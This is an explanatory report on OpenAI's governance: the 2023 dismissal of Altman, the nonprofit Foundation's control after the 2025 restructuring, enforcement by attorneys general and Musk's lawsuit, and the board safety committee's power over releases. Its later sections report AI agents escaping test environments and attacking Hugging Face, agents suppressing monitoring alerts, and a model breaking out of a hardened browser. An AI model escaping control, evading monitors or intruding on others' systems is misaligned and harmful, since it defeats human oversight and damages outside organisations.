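Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider. He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He called himself honest and trustworthy, criticised the way the board had removed him, and rejected the assessments of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley when Musk's lawyer put them to him. He said he came back because he cared about the mission and the people. The lawyer also pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so no court decided whether Altman had been candid.

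The closest thing to an official finding is the review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of two, Taylor and Summers, hired in December 2023. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not a full report.

According to the summary, the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and the board acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review found the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But WilmerHale also found that the directors had rushed, given important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and not let Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That leaves open whether the conduct justified removal, since a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive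 without being obliged to.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that restored Altman, and concluding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Still, the committee's findings in the old board's favour deserve more weight than its conclusion about Altman, because it had less reason to want them.

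According to the summary, concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal, which fits Toner's first account. The directors apparently did not think that a particular model was dangerous. They thought that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and some of the disputed statements were about safety procedures. The dispute still mattered for safety, because a part-time board that cannot trust the chief executive's information is unlikely to notice a dangerous model.

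### Why the dismissal did not last

The simplest explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The directors appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision, although she had supplied most of the evidence for it. They then refused to explain themselves. In their letter, employees complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The directors had a 52-page memo, but publishing it would have exposed Murati's role and might have invited a lawsuit over claims they had not checked.

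The directors acted secretly and quickly because losing one of their four votes would have ended the plan, and those votes were not secure. In October, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. If Toner had left, the other three would still have been a majority of the remaining five, but a replacement friendly to Altman would have ended that majority. A fair hearing would have given Altman time to find one director who would change sides. This risk gave the directors some excuse for not warning Altman, but less for having so little ready to tell employees after they dismissed him.

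Others conclude that no board could have won, because the staff and the investors held the practical power. The investors had little formal power, since they had agreed that the mission came first, and they never filed the lawsuits they had threatened. But Microsoft's offer made quitting much less risky for employees. They could expect to follow their chief executive to a company with ample computing power, and they might lose the share sale if they stayed under the old board. Some may have signed for other reasons. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The directors could not find out whether the employees would really quit without risking the loss of most of them.

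In June 2026, Murati still said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her appearance at a Bloomberg conference. The same report quotes Toner's view that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind. If Toner is right, the outcome was not inevitable. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had told the staff on Friday what she later told the court, she might have divided them or at least slowed the revolt. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judges that Murati's documents mostly make her own story more confusing.

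The settlement also suggests that the board still had some power. Altman had wanted every director who voted against him to resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. Altman also gave up his board seat and submitted to a review. These were real concessions, though he was back on the board less than four months later. The directors could still bargain because they alone could legally appoint their successors. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could outvote him.

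A third view is that the board lacked practical resources that even experienced directors would have needed. It had some outside advisers, but nobody who worked only for the board and could have tested the memo's claims before the vote. It depended on screenshots from one executive, passed on by another. The legal advice was also contested. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duty if she did not resign at once, because the dismissal might bring the company down. But her duty was to the mission, and a lawyer who answered only to the board might have told her that.

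The lack of a successor probably did the most damage. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days, counting Altman, and neither replacement would defend the board's decision. A written explanation of the decision, ready to release on the first afternoon, would have helped the board with the staff and with Shear. Employees who shared the directors' doubts also had little protection. Fortune (2024) reports that critics stayed quiet partly because they could lose their equity if they broke a non-disparagement clause.

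This third view fits the evidence best, because it explains why the directors' legal power lost its effect so quickly without assuming that they were fools or that Altman was irreplaceable. It doesn't prove that preparation would have worked. With a trusted successor and verified facts, the board might have kept much of the staff, but Microsoft would still have been free to hire the rest, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's money and computers.

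### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In March 2024, OpenAI announced the review's findings, Altman's return to the board, three new directors and several changes to its rules. Other changes followed, and they address some of the weaknesses of 2023 much better than others.

| Weakness in November 2023 | Later change | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A small board that Sutskever called inexperienced | Three new directors who had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart | It brought experience of running large organisations, but not independence from Altman by itself |
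| Complaints reached directors through two executives | An anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors | Directors can hear from more people, but still need someone to check the claims |
| Dispute over what Altman had disclosed about the start-up fund | A stronger conflict-of-interest policy | It helps only if executives disclose their interests |
| Critics risked their equity by speaking out | OpenAI withdrew the non-disparagement terms in May 2024 | Former employees can speak more freely |
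| The largest investor had almost no warning | A non-voting board observer for Microsoft, which gave up the role in July 2024 | It no longer applies |
| No successor whom the staff would accept | Nothing in the March 2024 announcement | The weakness remains, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Staff could leave together for a richer company | Nothing in the March 2024 announcement | The weakness remains |

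Stokel-Walker reports that the October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit in control of the business's board, and that a memorandum with California's attorney general gave OpenAI's safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release. These provisions matter for other reasons, but a lack of legal authority was not why the board lost in 2023.

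## What does OpenAI's nonprofit parent control today?

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, and can veto certain changes to the company. It no longer manages the business itself, and most of its directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board they oversee. The Foundation has less authority over the business than the nonprofit's board had when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but much more than it would have had under OpenAI's 2024 proposal.

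### From manager to parent

From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit business directly. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without going through a second board. The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and hired staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group, whose signatories include a former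 OpenAI employee and lawyers at advocacy organisations, had campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business? | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The company's own board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions on safety and security |
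| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence (AGI)? | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. On other matters, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. If the company lobbied against a safety law, the Foundation could object, but it would have to replace the directors to stop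 the lobbying.

The loss in the table's last row may matter more in the long run. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Both provisions ended with the restructuring.

### How the special shares work

The Foundation's control rests on Class N common stock, which only it holds. The terms appear in the California memorandum, an agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, its board alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new stock that would vote on directors. The Foundation can also block changes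 to the charter or bylaws that would single out the Class N holder for harm.

None of these rights depends on how much of the company the Foundation owns. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group's equity and Microsoft held about 27%, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Microsoft could not appoint any directors, despite its slightly larger stake. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Any shares issued since then would lower these percentages.

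The special shares can also protect the company's leaders. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit extra voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would chiefly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

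### Who can remove a company director?

Accounts of the restructuring differ on whether the Foundation alone can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but the company's charter shows that the Foundation shares this power. Not For Private Gain cites Article V, which also lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The California memorandum is consistent with this, since it gives the Foundation's board "sole power and authority" to appoint directors but omits "sole" when describing the power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction.

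Shareholders would struggle to use this power in the way critics fear, against directors who put the mission above returns. If votes follow equity and the October 2025 percentages still hold, the Foundation has 26% of the vote. If it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total. They would need Microsoft, because everyone else together had 47%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

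### Nine people on both boards

As of October 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them, including Altman, were also voting directors of OpenAI Group. The other two were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and may observe the company's board meetings, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September.

Critics object mainly to the overlap between the two boards. If the Foundation's board considered removing company directors, most of the voters would be judging their own colleagues, and some would be voting on their own seats. Not For Private Gain calls the power to appoint and remove directors "effectively meaningless" if those who hold it are loyal primarily to the company. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which the company's own chief compliance officer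 helps deliver.

A later update from Not For Private Gain (2026) also found that the Foundation had no chief executive by September 2026. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but the group found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July. Both run companies that OpenAI's website profiles as customers. OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence, though the ties alone do not show that either man is biased.

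Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI's side of the argument comes mostly from that testimony. Kolter said his committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and met no resistance. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

Kolter's testimony is good evidence against the charge that the Foundation never uses its powers. But it concerns a committee whose chair does not sit on the company's board, so it is weak evidence of how the nine shared directors would behave. Taylor's answer strengthens the critics' case, because the agreements with both states make the Foundation the company's overseer as well as a donor. A better defence of the overlap is that it gives the Foundation's directors direct knowledge of the business,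 whereas a wholly separate board would depend on what the company chose to tell it.

Christiano's appointment is the strongest evidence that OpenAI will accept a critical overseer. He once led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. Leaders who wanted only agreeable directors would be unlikely to have chosen him, though he has just one of eleven votes.

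Delaware and California both required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano meets the requirement as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the nine would have to leave the company's board. But the word may mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives.

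### What it would take to replace Altman

The Foundation cannot dismiss Altman directly, because OpenAI Group's board now chooses the chief executive. Under its October 2025 bylaws, that board apparently needs the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss him, according to Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*. Drecksler's newsletter relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, so the evidence is second-hand and comes from one side of a lawsuit.

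The newsletter may also have miscounted the votes Altman needed. It says that he needed only two other directors on his side to keep his job, at a time when the company had seven voting directors, six of them from outside. Two-thirds of six is four, so he would have needed three supporters, unless the rule requires more than two-thirds. With eight outside directors, as in October 2026, either reading requires six votes to dismiss him, so any three could prevent it.

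If six outside directors on the company's board agreed, they could dismiss Altman without any action by the Foundation. The Foundation's powers would matter if fewer than six agreed. Suppose that Kolter, Christiano and four of the directors who sit on both boards wanted him gone. On the company's board, the four would be two votes short. But together the six would be a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, which would be enough for it to act if its board decides by simple majority, the usual rule in Delaware.

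The Foundation could then remove some of the company directors who supported Altman. Removing two would leave four of the six votes against him, exactly two-thirds, and removing three would leave four of five. If the bylaws count empty seats, the Foundation would have to appoint replacements before the vote. It could not appoint Kolter, because the chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, and appointing Christiano would leave the Foundation without its second separate director. The company's board could then dismiss Altman and appoint a successor. Altman would remain a director unless the Foundation removed him from the board too.

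None of these steps requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, and shareholders would struggle to gather the votes to reverse them. A majority at the Foundation therefore has the formal power to replace Altman, but it would have to take more steps than the old board, which needed only four votes at a single meeting. Each extra step would give Altman's supporters more time to organise.

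To replace Altman, the Foundation would also need evidence and a successor, but it has no chief executive or known oversight staff to gather the evidence or find the successor. The California memorandum entitles it to use the company's employees and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's own board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. But those employees work for Altman, so it would be awkward to rely on them to investigate him.

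### The Foundation's wealth and OpenAI's listing

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot quotes. About $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The nonprofit started the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest American charity by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its holding. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

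The rights to further shares are probably the warrant that OpenAI granted in the restructuring. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years". *Not For Private Gain* describes the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years, and raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. This concern is weaker if the share price is checked only at the end of the period, because a quick rise that did not last would earn the Foundation nothing. Even without the warrant, the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in one company, so delaying an important model could cost it billions. Under the rule on safety decisions, directors may not weigh that loss, but they would still know about it.

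OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not made a final decision on timing, and Dina reported in July that the listing might come in 2027. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N rights last as long as the Foundation keeps the shares. But the Foundation's board may give up those rights, or agree to weaken them, after notifying California. Nine of that board's members would also be directors of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

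Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, removing a director would take about 78% of the other shareholders' votes instead of 90%. The Foundation could also sell some of its stock to pay for grants, which would reduce its stake further.

OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules, since one holder chooses all its directors. Even if it used the exemptions for controlled companies, the memorandum would still require a majority of its directors, and all members of three committees, to be independent. To list, OpenAI would also have to publish its charter and bylaws, including whatever rule it now has for dismissing its chief executive.

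## Can attorneys general, courts and donors hold a developer to its mission?

If the Foundation's directors agreed to give up control of OpenAI Group, stopping them would require a lawsuit, most likely by a state attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used the threat of a lawsuit in 2025 to change OpenAI's restructuring. Elon Musk, as a donor, also tried to enforce the mission in court, but lost because he sued too late.

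### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

A charity may serve so many people that none has a personal claim to its money, so American states rely mainly on the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, to protect it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, because it does business and holds assets in California.

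Donors have a narrower right to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court ruled, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity could sue too. The court saw practical problems in relying on one public official, but wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public.

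In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a chair in heart and chest surgery that it had endowed at UCLA. The gift's terms sent the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet certain conditions, and the donor complained that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers discussed the case in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that sent Musk's lawsuit to trial. She also relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of trust law, under which a donor who creates a charitable trust may enforce it.

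An ordinary gift does not create a charitable trust. The donor must have intended to create one, put property into it and given it a charitable purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company.

If a charity's leaders breach a trust, a California court can order them to stop, correct the breach or pay damages. In a case like OpenAI's, a judge might block a sale, return assets to the nonprofit or, if the breach was serious, remove directors. But judges usually leave choices among lawful policies to a charity's board. A court might stop the Foundation from selling its control of OpenAI Group for too little, but it would probably not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

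### The bargain over the 2025 restructuring

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half.

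Their leverage came largely from timing. Either could have sued to block the restructuring before it closed, and even a weak lawsuit might have delayed it for months. Delay would have been expensive because SoftBank, the Japanese company leading OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could reportedly cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

The attorneys general used this leverage to help win a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control. Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign were also putting pressure on OpenAI and probably contributed to the outcome.

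Jennings and Bonta both announced in late October that they would not object to the new plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives Bonta's office several rights that continue after the restructuring:

- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".
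- **Notice.** The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California.
- **Outside experts.** The office can hire experts to review any of these changes and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs.
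- **Court.** Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

Notice is much weaker than a veto, because if Bonta's office disliked a change, it would have to persuade a judge to stop it. Three weeks is very little time for a state that needed a year and a half to examine the original restructuring. The office has some protection against being rushed, since the 21 days do not start until the notice includes all material facts. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to its safety committee's authority, but with no minimum period. Delaware's announcement mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

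In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. His promise depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights, so California gave up little legally. But both attorneys general gave up their strongest bargaining position, because a judge who might have paused a proposed deal would be far more reluctant to unwind a completed one after investors had relied on it. They also let the nonprofit exchange its claim on all profits above the caps, and its authority over AGI, for shares and special voting rights. They might have insisted on a veto over later changes, or on fixed penalties if OpenAI broke its promises, but that would have risked a long lawsuit that they could lose.

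The memorandum also reflects interests other than the charity's. More than half of its opening clauses concern OpenAI's jobs, growth and commitment to California. The nonprofit's signatory was a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's business, which the nonprofit is supposed to oversee.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, a third of it in rent for its offices. He sued in August 2024, the year after he founded xAI, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and recover up to $134 billion in gains, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

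Musk first asked for an order to stop the restructuring before trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. But according to Fortune, she indicated that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan if they had created one.

OpenAI (2025) then asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to sue, that no trust existed and that several of his claims came too late. It also pointed out that he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which own the donations they receive and take only advice from donors. She ruled in January 2026 that Musk could still sue, and wrote that a contrary rule "would significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts" (quoted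 in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

Her order also described the evidence on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. In September 2017, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to it as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" (becoming a benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". After OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, it moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property it had developed into that company.

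The trial opened in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk went to trial with two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. They said he had wanted control of OpenAI himself, left when he could not get it, and sued only after starting a competitor.

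The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 5, 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI abandoned its original profit caps.

Much of the evidence in the January order favours OpenAI on this point. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but soon afterwards he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His strongest counterargument was that nobody seems to have told him the size of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

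On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury. Musk's expert had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave, and was still testifying when the jury reached its verdict.

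OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt is partly right, because the jury had to judge what Musk knew and whether to believe him. But neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached it.

Those questions could return in another case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so a state claim about the 2019 transfers might still be in time. But Bonta would struggle to explain why he didn't bring it before accepting the restructuring.

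Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling from that court had been reported as of early December 2026. The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported this one. Part of the case also continues in her court. An order she issued in July could lead her to consider Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). A losing party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them.

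### Why California sued under consumer law

Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026, over the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

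The complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta had negotiated with OpenAI for a year and a half as a supervisor of charities, but he sued it under laws that apply to ordinary companies.

These laws probably suit the facts better than charity law does. To win a charity case, Bonta would have to show that the Foundation's directors betrayed its purpose, and they could answer that they made an honest judgment about risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The memorandum would not have helped much either, because its main safety terms concern who makes decisions and on what grounds, and an agent's escape does not necessarily breach them.

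The suit also raises doubts about how much California learns from its regular meetings with OpenAI. A state that learns a lot from such meetings should have less need for subpoenas, but Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. However, the office sued less than seven weeks after serving that subpoena, which is not much time to produce a large set of documents.

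Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted every customer OpenAI misled. But any penalty on the Foundation would come from charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would therefore matter more than the fines.

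OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

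Pusateri's complaint has some merit, since Anthropic also found that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it is no defence to the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. A more serious worry is that other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, because Bonta uses OpenAI's safety disclosures against it, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. But Bonta is also suing over incidents that OpenAI did not disclose, so publishing less would carry a legal risk too.

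### How the enforcers compare

Attorneys general and donors must go to court to get anything OpenAI will not agree to, and courts cannot start cases themselves.

| | Attorney general | Donor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Can sue over any charity in the state's jurisdiction | Must have a special interest, such as a gift with conditions | Must wait for someone with standing to sue |
| Information | Meetings, notices and subpoenas | Little before suing, then documents and sworn testimony | Mainly what the parties present |
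| Speed | Over a year to review the restructuring; about four months from the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit | 21 months from Musk's filing to a verdict | Days or weeks for an emergency order, years for a full case |
| Remedies | Can negotiate conditions, but needs a judge to impose them | Needs a judge to impose any remedy | Can block deals, order repayment and impose penalties |
| Political exposure | High, because voters elect the attorney general in both states | None from voters, but may have private motives | Low for federal judges, who serve for life; California's judges face elections |

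Attorneys general have been the most effective of the three so far, though mainly because OpenAI needed to close a deal. They will have similar leverage whenever the Foundation wants to sell control or weaken its special shares. They have less leverage over daily decisions, such as how to test a model, because no transaction depends on their approval. An attorney general must also weigh a lawsuit against the jobs and tax revenue a large employer brings to the state, and a successor may have other priorities.

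Musk had conflicts of interest as a defender of OpenAI's mission. He ran a competitor, and in 2025 OpenAI rejected his $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets. Yet his lawsuit put more of OpenAI's internal history on the public record than either attorney general's review did, including Brockman's notes and testimony about the 2023 crisis. A donor with a grudge and a large legal budget may investigate things that a busy public office would leave alone. Few charities have such a donor, and a company that raises its money from investors may have none.

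### Developers with no charity above them

Attorneys general can protect OpenAI's mission only because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. Anthropic has a trust, but the company and some of its shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, rather than a state official. California could still bring an unfair-competition or nuisance case against any of these developers if the developer's AI agents attacked outsiders. Unlike with OpenAI, however, the state would have no right to 21 days' notice before a founder rewrote the company's purpose. Musk did not need any attorney general's consent to drop xAI's public benefit status in 2024.

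## Can a board safety committee overrule management?

A board committee can act before a model's release and without a court, whereas attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong and need a judge to impose anything a company refuses. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board, has the clearest published power of this kind at any frontier developer. But there is no public record of it winning a serious dispute with management, or of anyone telling it about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

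### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model rated Critical, the highest risk level in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release.

The process starts with tests of whether a model is Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating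 on September 1.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then recommends safeguards. For a Critical model, these must cover development as well as release. OpenAI held back its largest training run until August 28 and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the group had no written standard for which safeguards would be enough. The framework listed none for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. A September review by Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without making the update.

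OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

The SSC can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets every threshold in the framework. It is less clear whether the SSC must approve each major release or may simply step in. The framework gives it "oversight" of leadership's decisions. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that it has the final say. The California memorandum promises it "an effective approval right" under a contract that OpenAI has not published. Kolter, the committee's chair, referred in court to its "final review" of models, which suggests that it normally examines them before release.

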